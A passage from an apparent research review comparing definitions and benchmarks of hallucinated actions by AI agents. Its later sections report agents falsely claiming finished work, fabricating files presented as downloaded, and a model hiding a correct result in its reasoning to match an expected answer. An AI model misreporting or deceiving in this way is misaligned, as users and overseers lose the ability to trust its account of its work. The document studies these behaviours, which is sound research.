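However, this explanation refers to beliefs, while the formal definition mentions only observable claims, so they can classify the same output differently. Liu and colleagues also set aside incentive errors, in which a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. If such a model confidently states something false, the formal definition still calls the output a hallucination. Conversely, in another of their examples, an agent's internal picture of a web page omits a Submit button that the page does have, and the agent replies that it is unsure how to continue. The agent's picture is wrong and the task fails, but the formal definition doesn't count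 this as a hallucination because the agent has claimed nothing false. An outside checker can apply only the version about claims, unless it can read the model's beliefs from its internals.

### Whether taking the soap claims that the cupboard is open

To apply the definition to an action, someone has to turn the action into claims, and a robot policy that outputs only joint positions produces no text to start from. How they do this can determine whether the action counts as hallucinated. Liu and colleagues leave the choice to whoever designs the evaluation and ask only that it be open to inspection.

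If a plan begins with "take the soap" and the soap is in a closed cupboard, the step can be read as assuming that the cupboard is open. That assumption is false, so on this view the action is hallucinated. But the model may have represented the cupboard as closed and left out the step of opening it, in which case it wrote the same plan without assuming anything false.

Researchers who classify errors run into this ambiguity. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests language models on plans for a simulated kitchen. One prompt has a model check its own draft against a list of common errors. The list classes taking something from a closed container as a state-tracking error and forgetting to open a container as a missing step. The soap plan fits both entries. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a missing prerequisite as a logic error and reserves "hallucination"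 for fabricated facts and results, so the soap plan would not be a hallucination in its scheme.

Linguists have a test that could settle which assumptions count. To find out what a sentence takes for granted, they negate it and check which assumptions remain. "Don't open the washing machine" still takes for granted that there is a washing machine. "Don't take the soap" takes for granted that there is soap, but not that the cupboard is open. By this test, a plan assumes something false if it names a missing object, but not if it only skips a step, such as opening the cupboard. Liu and colleagues don't propose this test, but it classifies the missing button the same way theirs does. Its weakness is that it relies on the grammar of sentences, and many agents issue commands in formats that lack that grammar.

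A designer could instead read every precondition of an action as a claim. "Take the soap" would then include the claim that the cupboard is open, and "fill the basin from the tap" the claim that water reaches the tap. Any action with an unmet precondition would then include a false claim, so the definition would give nearly the same results as the feasibility test. If each action were also read as a claim that it will help achieve the goal, every failed plan would count as hallucinated, including the planning errors that Liu and colleagues wanted to keep separate. Their view remains distinct only if the designer limits which assumptions count as claims, or has separate evidence of what the agent took to be true.

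An agent's own words can supply such evidence. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check the final answers of agents that browse the web. In one case an agent reported that the medical website WebMD recognises burnout as a real condition, although the only page it had reached was a list of loosely related search results. A judge model compared the claims in each answer with the agent's screenshots, and its verdicts agreed with human ones about 91 per cent of the time on a sample of 126 runs. This comparison tested whether the claims matched what the agent had seen, not whether they were true, but the result suggests that a model can extract and check claims fairly reliably when the output is prose.

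An agent's words are a less reliable guide to the action that follows them. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of agents that operate screens into eight types. One is inventing a screen element, like the Submit button. Another includes cases where the agent's reasoning contradicts its final action. An agent might write that it will press "Confirm Payment", which exists, and then try to click "submit-btn", which does not. A checker that read only the reasoning would miss the false claim in the command.

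Asking the model to write down the state before each step can help classify the error in the soap example. A model that writes "cupboard: open" has made a false claim, while one that writes "cupboard: closed" and takes the soap anyway has skipped a step. Lu and colleagues tried a similar prompt that had models predict each action's effects and check its preconditions before committing to it. For GPT-5.4, failures that blocked an action fell from 1.75 to 0.47 per plan, though the model also had a higher reasoning setting. Their ordinary prompt had already warned models to open containers before taking anything out, so an omission there is harder to excuse as a habit carried over from human speech.

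### Asking questions instead of interpreting actions

The same group's companion benchmark avoids most of the extraction problem. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, describe a situation to a model, ask it short questions about that situation, and have a program mark the answers. Each answer is already a claim, so nobody has to infer one from an action. The questions come from three settings:

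- 839 concern small grid worlds containing objects, doors, fire and floods.
- 350 concern chess positions, which the researchers make unfamiliar by playing 14 random legal moves from a known puzzle.
- 529 concern sessions in which an agent carried out software tasks by typing commands.

Models answered well when the information was given to them directly. On the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 got 0.4 per cent of these perceptual questions wrong and Claude Opus 4.6 got 3.7 per cent wrong. Questions about causes and effects, such as which squares a flood would leave passable, were much harder, with error rates of 25.3 and 20.1 per cent respectively. Causal errors matter for planning because a plan depends on predictions as well as on what is currently in view. Extended thinking did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 24.0 per cent of the causal questions wrong with it and 19.7 per cent without it.

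Some levels contain signs that contradict what the model can observe, and the model is supposed to trust the observation. Even strong models partly deferred to the signs. Written rules can apparently distract a model even when they are true. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error rate of 42.0 per cent with an accurate notice board and 28.4 per cent without one.

In the command-line sessions, the hardest questions were those whose correct answer was "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 gave some other answer to 23.1 per cent of them, compared with errors on 0.9 per cent of the perceptual questions. HalluWorld counts any other answer to a "cannot determine" question as a hallucination, but it isn't obvious that the formal definition does. An answer that goes beyond the evidence may happen to be true, and the definition excludes claims whose truth value is unknown. Every such answer counts as a hallucination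 only if it is read as also claiming that the session settles the matter, so even a test made of questions requires claim extraction.

HalluWorld mostly measures the beliefs that a model states, and only indirectly what it would do. For the command-line questions, the tested models read a record of tasks that an agent running GPT-4o-mini had carried out. A separate grid-world experiment compared models that answered questions while navigating with models that answered about the same routes without moving. Navigating often reduced errors for reasoning models, especially on causal questions and those with uncertain answers, but it could increase errors on tasks that relied on memory. A model's claims about a situation can therefore depend on whether it is acting in that situation.

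### Instructions that do not match the scene

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on false assumptions in household planning. In *HEAL*, they gave 12 models instructions that did not fit the scene and recorded which missing objects the models included anyway. They are a different team from the Chakraborty and colleagues who wrote about hallucinating cars.

Each model received a household instruction and a written list of the objects present, with their current and possible states. It had to write goals in a formal language called linear temporal logic, for example, that the soap should be inside the washing machine. Other software would then turn the goals into actions. HEAL therefore tests goals rather than actions, but a goal that names a missing object leads to actions that depend on that object.

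The definition of hallucination is narrow enough for a program to apply. Let O be the set of objects in the scene and S the set of states that objects can have. An output y for an input x receives one of two values:

H(x, y) = 1 if y names an object outside O or a goal state outside S, and 0 otherwise

This definition checks only the names of objects and states, not preconditions, so it does not test whether the cupboard is open. The formula is also looser than its accompanying examples. S contains the states of all objects, so a "folded" washing machine would pass, whereas in the examples a state counts as invented if it is not on the list for that particular object.

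Chakraborty and colleagues started from prompts in the Embodied Agent Interface, for both of its simulators, and altered them in four ways to produce 2,574 new prompts:

- **Distractors:** the instruction mentions an object that is absent and that the task does not need.
- **Removed objects:** the scene loses something that the task does need.
- **Synonyms:** objects in the scene get new names, such as "pail" for "bucket".
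- **Contradiction:** objects from an unrelated scene replace the original ones, so everything the task needs is missing.

Adding distractors or synonyms leaves the original goals correct. For removed objects and contradictions, the researchers treat producing no plan as the correct response.

Their main measure is the number of invented objects in an output divided by the number of all objects it names. Some of the VirtualHome results are:

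| Invented objects (% of objects named) | Original prompts | Distractors | Removed objects | Synonyms | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |

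GPT-4o almost never invented an object when the instruction fitted the scene, but when the two contradicted each other, more than a third of the objects it named were missing from the scene. This share depends on how many objects an output names, since one invented object is 50 per cent of two but only 10 per cent of ten. The researchers therefore also checked whether each missing object that the model might plausibly have named appeared in the output. Under contradiction, GPT-4o named the missing object in 60.9 per cent of these checks in VirtualHome, but in only 9.9 per cent in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions are closer to the required goals.

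The ranking of models depends on what counts as the truth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o with synonyms (31.0 against 22.6 per cent) but much better under contradiction (14.4 against 36.8 per cent). A model that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" has described the room correctly in ordinary English, and is wrong only if the reference world is the list of names. A checker that treated the two words as the same object would presumably bring Claude's 31.0 per cent back towards the 2.1 per cent of the original prompts. Strict matching is still useful because a controller may be unable to find an object under the wrong name, but it measures consistent naming, while the contradiction prompts test whether a model detects that the object isn't there.

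The distractor prompts raise a different problem. One instruction is to put books on a shelf and be careful not to bump into the printer, although the scene has no printer. A model turned this warning into a goal that the robot must not touch the printer. HEAL counts the output as a hallucination because it names a missing object. Yet the robot can satisfy that goal without doing anything, and the resulting plan may be perfect, so it would have no fault under the feasibility view. Liu and colleagues' definition could support HEAL's verdict if an evaluator extracted the claim that a printer exists, but the person who wrote the instruction made that claim first.

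Some models noted that an object was missing before they used it. Given a laundry task in a scene with only a table, a cupboard and a plate, a small reasoning model wrote that the washing machine wasn't on the list, then decided to assume it was there. It is hard to tell whether this is a false belief or a guess made to get the task done. The guess is plausible, since people seldom ask for laundry in a home without a washing machine, and a list of objects may be incomplete. HEAL, however, treats the list as complete. More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model keep to the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of inventing objects under contradiction was 36.0 per cent with its thinking mode on and 18.4 per cent with it off.

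Telling three smaller models exactly which objects were missing and asking them to revise their answers helped only partly. For Gemma 2 9B in VirtualHome, this lowered the hallucination rate from 27.1 to 4.4 per cent for tasks with distractors, but only from 52.6 to 38.2 per cent for contradictory tasks. A model can remove a distractor and still have a normal task to complete, but nothing remains of a contradictory task once every missing object is removed. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble rejecting a task. In a smaller trial with distractors, three models that could process images named fewer missing objects when given both a picture and a written list than when given either alone.

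### Wrong plans without invented objects

A model's goal can be badly wrong even when it involves only objects that are in the scene. In one HEAL task, the instruction was to turn on a washing machine, but the scene had a shower and no washing machine. The model set the goal of turning on the shower. In another, the instruction was to pick up and stroke a cat. The model wrote that there was no cat and that it could not fulfil the goal, but then set a goal of picking up and holding a pair of trousers.

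The cat task closely fits what Liu and colleagues call a planning error, because the model stated the relevant fact correctly and then chose a useless action. The shower case is less clear, since the model may have falsely assumed that the shower would do the washing. Neither output names a missing object, so both pass HEAL's test.

A model that rarely invents objects can still produce many plans that use the wrong real ones. Among the VirtualHome outputs that passed the test under contradiction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an empty plan or a refusal in 66.4 per cent of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 19.0 per cent, against an ideal of 100 per cent. When a needed object was removed, the figures were 5.7 and 7.1 per cent. A detector trained on HEAL's labels would learn to accept such plans.

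### Results from newer models

HEAL's models are old (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024), and later work has not brought the test up to date. *3D-VCD* (2026) reuses the distractor prompts to test a way of reducing hallucinations, but on Llama 3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before the method was applied, the Qwen model hallucinated 4.13 per cent of objects. HEAL reported 26.4 per cent in VirtualHome and 15.8 per cent in BEHAVIOR for a Qwen model of that size, so the results are hard to compare even though the tests share a name.

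Other tests suggest that newer models invent fewer objects. *TaskGround* (2026) describes a household task in a scene with hundreds of valid object numbers. GPT-4o filled its plan with placeholders such as "bread_id", which the simulator could not interpret, while GPT-5 completed the task. This is only one example, and a placeholder is an odd sort of hallucination because it resembles an unfilled blank more than a claim that something exists.

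In SIMMER (March 2026), Lu and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, a full list of the available objects and actions and asked them to plan 100 cooking tasks. Between 66 and 85 per cent of the plans from those three models contained at least one action that the simulator rejected. Across all six models, invented objects and actions made up only a "small but notable portion" of these failures. The most common failures came from ignoring the limits of the robot's body, such as grabbing an egg while already holding a bowl. Hallucination is therefore a minor problem in these plans if only the names of objects count as claims, but the main problem if "grab the egg" also counts as claiming that the robot's hand is empty.

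Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in plans that use software tools. When models had to write a complete plan in advance, a judge model found hallucinations in 9.3 per cent of GPT-4o's plans and 3.8 per cent of GPT-5's. Logic errors, which include missing prerequisites, fell further, from 36.4 to 6.3 per cent. Sun and colleagues also removed a necessary tool from some tasks, much as HEAL removed objects. GPT-5 refused 75 per cent of these tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 65 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16 per cent. A model that doesn't refuse may have invented the missing tool or misused another one, and the refusal rates don't separate these failures as HEAL does. None of these tests repeats HEAL's contradiction prompts, so they can't show how far GPT-4o's rate of 36.8 per cent has fallen in later models.

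### Assumptions the agent could not have checked

In Liu and colleagues' definition, the view describes what the model can observe, but the truth function uses the reference world. In one of their examples, a model with no document to consult names the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize. They still call the answer a hallucination because the official records exist, even though the model cannot see them.

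The tap is therefore as difficult a case for this view as for the feasibility test, at least if "fill the basin from the tap" claims that water reaches the tap. A rule that checks only whether the named objects exist avoids the problem, since the tap does exist, but only because it ignores the water.

Jin and colleagues compare an agent's action with the best choice available to an agent with the same information. They call the action hallucinated only if the agent prefers it to that choice and it is worse by more than a set margin. They introduced this condition to avoid blaming agents for things the screen did not show. By their standard, trying the tap is not a hallucination if it is sensible given the information the robot has, even though no water comes out.

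## The view that a hallucinated action ignores what the agent was told or shown

Other researchers avoid the difficulty with the tap by judging an action against the agent's own context: its instructions, the record of its past actions, and what it can currently observe. They count an action as hallucinated if it conflicts with or disregards that context. Filling the basin from the tap is therefore not hallucinated, because nothing in the robot's instructions or observations conflicts with it.

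Of all the definitions, this one stays closest to faithfulness in text, with the agent's context in place of the source document.

### Three ways to be unfaithful

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, give the fullest version of this view, for agents that work on websites, in office software and on code. An action can be unfaithful to any of three parts of the context:

- **Task instructions.** The agent breaks a constraint, pursues an irrelevant goal or acts on wishes that the user never expressed.
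- **Interaction history.** The agent repeats a step it has already completed, or ignores the result of an earlier one.
- **Current observations.** The agent misrepresents or disregards what is in front of it, for instance by clicking a button that is not on the page.

Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, which include any incorrect or suboptimal action, whatever its cause. An agent might press buttons at random because it does not know the software, or try to walk before standing up. It might also lose track of early events because they no longer fit in the text it can process at once. Zhang and colleagues call an action hallucinated only if it results from fabricated or misperceived information about the context.

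One of their own cases casts doubt on the subset claim. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, an agent asked the chief technology officer, played by another language model, to approve taking some code repositories offline for an inspection. The officer asked how long this would last. The agent answered one to two weeks, though its context gave no duration. If the inspection then took ten days, the answer would be true and the outcome fine, but the agent would still have made up the estimate. Maynez and colleagues similarly count an unsupported year in a summary as a hallucination even when the year is right. The agent's action is wrong only if "wrong" also covers acting without grounds.

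The same case shows how this view differs from the definition by Liu, Gangal and colleagues, which is based on a reference world. If nobody had yet decided how long the inspection would take, it was unknown whether "one to two weeks" was true, so their definition would not count the claim as a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues would count it because nothing the agent was told or shown supported it.

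### Freezing an agent before its decision

Hallucinations in agents are hard to reproduce, because two runs of the same task soon diverge. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked through failures in existing tests for situations that repeatedly led agents astray, and settled on six:

- **Out-of-scope queries:** someone asks the agent a reasonable question that its context does not answer.
- **Unexpected transitions:** an action does not change the environment as the agent expected.
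- **Unachievable goals:** the user asks for something that the environment does not contain.
- **Ill-specified instructions:** the task description is ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, and this becomes clear only once the agent starts work.
- **Flawed history:** the record contains repeated actions, or errors that the environment has pointed out.
- **Pop-up distractions:** an advertisement, survey or notification interrupts the task.

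They ran agents on tasks likely to produce these situations and discarded failures with other causes, such as getting lost on a website. From the remaining runs, they selected steps where the context contained enough evidence for a correct decision, and saved everything the agent could see at each step as a snapshot. Any model can then receive a snapshot and propose the next action, so all models face the same decision. To get more cases, they had OpenAI's o4-mini edit some snapshots, for example by writing new questions for a colleague to ask.

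The unexpected transitions include the most alarming case. An agent in TheAgentCompany had to tell several employees that their passwords were invalid:

1. It sent the first message to Mike Chen.
2. To reach Mark Johnson's conversation, it had to click button 57. It added Mark's name to the click command, which made the command invalid.
3. Nothing happened, and the screen still showed the conversation with Mike.
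4. The agent carried on as though it had switched conversations, and sent Mark's password to Mike.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the malformed click to poor knowledge of web interfaces, so the click was wrong but not hallucinated. The hallucination came at the last step, when the agent ignored a screen that showed whose conversation was open. They add that such a mistake can lead to others. If Mike replies with a new password, the agent may take it for Mark's and set it for both accounts.

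The last step would pass a feasibility test, since the agent could send the message and did, but it would fail a test for false assumptions because the agent assumed that Mark's conversation was open. That test and Zhang and colleagues' test would give different results only if the screen had been wrong. To create more cases like this one, the researchers found steps where an agent switched between people, and they replaced the next screen with a copy of the previous one.

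A judge model, again o4-mini, reads the agent's written reasoning and proposed action and gives a score. The instructions for the judge differ between situations, but in each of them 2 means faithful, 1 incomplete and 0 hallucinated. After a failed transition, an agent scores 2 if it notes the failure and adapts, 1 if it retries without seeming to notice, and 0 if it continues as though the action had worked. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that score 0. Some of the results are:

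| Snapshots scored as hallucinated (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope queries | 37.1 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 49.6 |
| Unexpected transitions | 20.5 | 26.9 | 38.5 | 56.4 |
| Unachievable goals | 45.7 | 41.2 | 59.3 | 65.0 |
| Ill-specified instructions | 20.3 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 39.1 |
| Flawed history, repeated actions | 32.5 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 43.8 |
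| Flawed history, errors | 18.5 | 32.5 | 31.1 | 37.7 |
| Pop-up distractions | 15.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| All snapshots | 29.0 | 30.8 | 33.9 | 43.3 |

These rates describe decisions the researchers chose because agents tend to get them wrong, so they do not show how often an agent hallucinates in ordinary work. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier.

The judge is another source of error. On 160 sample cases, o4-mini gave the same score as human annotators 75.6 per cent of the time, and 78.9 per cent of the time on the hallucinated cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the annotators slightly more often overall (76.9 per cent) and much more often on the hallucinated cases (89.5 per cent). Because the judges and annotators disagreed this often, the gap of less than two points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash means little.

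The label does not always match the definition. After several failed attempts to send a presentation through the chat program, one agent said it could not do so and asked the user to send the file. Zhang and colleagues list this among the hallucinated responses, while conceding that such agents "do not hallucinate success". The agent had read its screen correctly and reported the problem honestly. At most, it gave up too early. The judge's instructions don't clearly support the label, because they reserve a score of 0 for agents that fail to notice the problem.

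### Finding where a hallucination began

The password leak had its origin one step before the hallucination. In longer tasks the origin may be many steps back, and some researchers classify hallucinations by the stage of the agent's work in which they arise. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, survey this research using a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. The world has a true state s, the agent receives an observation o that reveals only part of it, and it keeps a belief state b, its own picture of the situation. In each round it forms a plan p from its beliefs and the goal g, and then turns the plan into an action a:

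p = Φ(b, g), a = E(b, p)

Here Φ stands for the agent's reasoning and E for its execution of the plan. The feasibility test compares an action with s, while Zhang and colleagues compare it with g and the record of past actions and observations. Neither definition requires access to b, although the agent's written reasoning may give some evidence of it.

Lin and colleagues distinguish five types of hallucination, which arise in reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation and communication between agents, and list eighteen causes. Their very broad definition covers "fictitious or erroneous operations" that an agent performs through overconfidence. It separates these from other errors mainly on the grounds that they often originate inside the agent, which is also true of most planning mistakes. The causes of reasoning hallucinations include omitting a necessary subgoal, adding a redundant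 one and putting subgoals in the wrong order. Li and colleagues' program for household plans sorted very similar faults into separate classes and used "hallucination" only for invented names.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, a different team from the one behind the reference world, tested whether models can find the step at which a hallucination began. They collected 693 runs, with an average of 7.6 steps, from seven systems built mainly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The tasks ranged from general knowledge and mathematics to the use of software tools. Five categories cover the places where a hallucination can start, and four of them divide further, which gives 14 kinds in all:

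- **Planning:** the agent introduces false facts or sets subgoals that do not fit the task.
- **Retrieval:** it searches for the wrong thing, finds incorrect material or misrepresents what it found.
- **Reasoning:** it makes an error of fact, mathematics, science or general inference.
- **Human interaction:** incorrect information from the user enters the run.
- **Tool use:** it omits a necessary tool, calls an unnecessary one, gives a tool the wrong inputs or runs conflicting tools in parallel.

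The categories suggest a comparison with context, but the test for hallucination is a reference answer. A run counts as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the known correct one. The responsible step is then the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y_gt and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y_gt }

In this formula, τ is the run, y(τ) is its final answer, y_gt is the correct answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run that results from correcting step t and letting the agent continue. An agent that invents a fact but still reaches the right answer has not hallucinated by this standard. There may also be no single step whose correction makes the final answer right, as when an agent makes two unrelated mistakes and repeats the second whenever someone corrects the first.

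Human annotators identified the responsible steps with help from solutions that two models had drafted. Before discussion, they agreed on 98.9 per cent of the verdicts about whether an answer was wrong, but on only 77.9 per cent of the steps. Even people found it harder to trace the cause of a wrong answer than to recognise one with the correct answer at hand.

Models did much worse, though partly because of how Liu, Yang and colleagues selected the runs. They removed runs that ended without an answer or had only one or two steps. They then had four models judge each remaining run, and discarded it if all four agreed on both the verdict and the step. This filtering was meant to leave difficult runs, and the same four models were among the 13 tested.

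Gemini 2.5 Pro found the step responsible for the hallucination in 41.1 per cent of the hallucinated runs, the best result with an ordinary prompt. Random guessing scored 8.7 per cent, and the open models averaged 10.9 per cent. Gemini located 64.4 per cent of the reasoning hallucinations but only 14.6 per cent of those in tool use. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6 per cent on tool use. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that tool errors are harder to locate because a model has to track how each call changed the environment. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its accuracy from 32.7 to 42.7 per cent but more than tripled the text it had to process.

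### What the record can settle

Judging an action by the agent's context is practical because that context is on record. A checker needs only the instructions, screens and tool results that the agent received, not the true state of a kitchen or a company's servers. This method is also fairer to the agent, since it does not fault the agent for not knowing facts that nobody gave it.

This definition misses harmful actions that are faithful to a wrong observation. If the messaging program had displayed Mark's name above Mike's conversation, the agent would have sent Mark's password to Mike and done the same damage while following its context. Zhang and colleagues mention that the text description of a page, which many agents read in place of an image, can be inaccurate. A company therefore cannot rely on this definition alone to measure how often its agents leak passwords, though it may find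 the definition very useful for deciding whether to repair the agent or the display.

Liu, Yang and colleagues take the opposite view without arguing for it. Their human-interaction category of hallucination includes cases where the agent adopts a user's mistake, even though the agent is then being faithful to its context.

Under this view, disobedience also counts as a hallucinated action. A robot that knows the house rule and washes the shirt in the shower anyway acts against its instructions, so it falls into Zhang and colleagues' first category even if everything it believes about the room and the rule is true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues exclude ignored instructions for this reason. Including them keeps the definition simple, because instructions are part of the context. But the term then covers both agents that misread their situation and agents that read it correctly and disobeyed.

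An example from WorkArena, a test built on office software, shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. The task was to sort a list of incidents by "Company eye", a column that did not exist and whose name a program had made up from random words. An agent running GPT-4o wrote that it could see "Company" among the options and selected that. It may have misread the instruction, or it may have picked the nearest match, as a person might after assuming a typo. Zhang and colleagues call the click hallucinated because the agent could have reported that the column was missing. HEAL's check for invented names would not have flagged the click, because the button was real.

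This case also shows that parts of a context can contradict each other. The instruction implied that the column existed and the screen showed that it didn't, so no way of sorting the list could be faithful to both. Zhang and colleagues resolve the conflict by instructing the judge to favour the screen and reward an agent for reporting the problem. This amounts to a conflict policy of the kind Liu, Gangal and colleagues require, but it is part of the scoring rather than the definition.

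Useful steps that the context doesn't mention, such as fetching a sponge, are as much a problem for this view as for the extrinsic test. Zhang and colleagues largely avoid the problem by testing only moments when the context contains enough evidence for a correct decision. Anyone who applies their definition to whole runs would have to say which unmentioned steps are allowed.

### Reports of work that never happened

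Agents can also give false descriptions of what they have done. An agent might try to edit a page without permission, receive an error, and then tell the user that it has changed the page. It has then made a false statement as well as taken a bad action. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of risky agent runs, labels the attempt as a problem of capability and the later claim as a "state false report".

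An agent's report of what it did is supposed to match its actions, so the ordinary tests for hallucination in text apply to it, with the log of those actions as the source. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares one agent's statement "All tests pass" with a log of twelve actions. The agent had read files and searched their text but had never run a test.

Several groups measured such reports in 2026. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. The researchers did not break any tools or make the tasks impossible, and every collection was small enough for the model to read in full. A program then checked the log to see which files the agent had opened. The standard was lenient: a file counted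 as opened if the log contained even one line unique to it.

In 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 made a false claim in 73.6 per cent of its incomplete runs and almost never just left the gap unmentioned. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in 9.8 per cent and left the gap unmentioned in 65.9 per cent. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

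Reports from everyday work are often inaccurate too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) read 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2 per cent). Of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3 per cent overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent said its change ensured that certain database tables would exist. The agent had made the change, but the new code discarded every command it was meant to run, because each began with a comment.

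Yang and colleagues use a standard similar to the one for summaries. A claim is unfaithful if the records contradict it or don't establish it, so an unfaithful claim may still be true. They contrast their work with MIRAGE-Bench, which judges a single next action. The reports they study may combine many steps and describe several earlier states of the code. Their detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim with the log. It scored 93.1 per cent on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model with a simple prompt.

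Logs do not always contain enough evidence to check a claim, however. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the withdrawn claims because the records did not show the state of the work at the time. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building and modifying other agents, warns that an action marked as completed in a log may not have had its intended effect. It therefore also checks the resulting files and system state, and found contradicted claims in 13 of 33 runs in which a modified agent delivered something. In all nine unsupported reports on creating or improving other agents, the agent claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion.

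Users' complaints provide similar evidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of agent failures, found that 10.3 per cent of those accounts involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. This is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents do this overall.

### Hallucination or deception

Few of these researchers call a false report a hallucination. Yang and colleagues call it unfaithful reporting, and Smyth and colleagues call it overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from hallucination. They judge a hallucination against the input or world knowledge and an overclaim against the agent's own tool records, though they note that those records are already in the agent's context. Zhang and colleagues count conflict with the agent's history as hallucination, and they give a score of 0 to an agent that announces a task complete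 after overlooking a colleague's reply. A false claim such as "I have read every file" can therefore be a hallucination under Zhang and colleagues' scheme and an overclaim under Smyth and colleagues' scheme, although both would check it against the same log.

Other papers call this behavior deception. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) applies the term to agents that could not complete a task and guessed or simulated the result without saying so. Some created a file and presented it as one they had downloaded. *DecepEval* (2026) uses a judge to check whether an agent has falsely claimed completion, and records deception and ordinary error as separate verdicts.

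Developers mostly treat the behaviour as a matter of honesty. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours, and that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models. According to the agency Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's June card, the rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6.

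Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that during training the model sometimes fabricated program output for work it had not done. In the company's internal use, under 0.01 per cent of monitored responses seriously misrepresented the computation behind an answer. This figure is hard to compare with Yang and colleagues' 37.2 per cent. Anthropic counted individual responses that its automated monitoring had caught and that were at least as serious as a published example, while Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one unsupported claim. The card also places "input hallucination" in a section called "Misleading users", which blurs the boundary between the labels.

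A log can show that a report is false, but calling the report deception also requires evidence about the agent's beliefs (b in Lin and colleagues' model). Anthropic published an example with such evidence, in which Claude Opus 5 deceived in the ordinary sense of the word by hiding the right result. The model calculated 3,300 for a multiple-choice question, but that was not one of the options. It guessed that the answer key had a different value, and wrote in its private reasoning that it would leave out a figure that would expose the inconsistency. It then presented about 3,600 as the result of the calculation.

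The agent that reported passing tests left no such trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* suggests that agents making claims of this kind may well believe them. The forum post *why do models task game* similarly suggests that false claims of completion might come from a crude habit or a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted. Both labels can apply to the same claim. Under Liu, Gangal and colleagues' definition, a false claim is a hallucination whatever the motive, so Claude's calculation would fit both.

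Whatever its label, a false report can become part of another agent's context. Yang and colleagues point out that agents resuming work often rely on an earlier agent's account of it. Anthropic also reports signs that Claude Opus 5 passes on claims from the agents it directs without verifying them. If one agent falsely reports that all tests pass and a second agent releases the software because of that report, the second agent has acted faithfully on everything it was told.

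## The view that breaking a rule, falling short or making no progress is enough

An agent can be faithful to everything it was told and still give its users faulty software. Some researchers judge an agent's actions by what users need. In their view, an action can count as hallucinated because it breaks a rule, falls short of the desired result or makes no progress, whatever the agent knew or assumed.

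### A definition for developers to fill in

Chakraborty and colleagues, who described the car sent to a closed petrol station, give the broadest version of this view. They reviewed earlier uses of the word "hallucination" and found little agreement. Question-answering researchers mostly used it for false or fabricated claims, while robotics researchers also used it for attempts to handle objects that don't exist, wrong judgements about what a robot can do, and high confidence in bad plans.

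Their "flexible definition" is meant to cover all these cases. An output is hallucinated if it conflicts with constraints, departs from the desired behaviour or has nothing to do with the task, and could still pass as plausible. The definition uses four characteristics:

- **Compliance:** the output meets hard constraints, which it may never break.
- **Desirability:** the output tries to meet soft constraints, which a cost or reward function measures.
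- **Relevancy:** the output stays within a defined set of topics.
- **Plausibility:** the output resembles normal examples in form, according to a scoring function called a critic.

Chakraborty and colleagues fill these in for several kinds of task:

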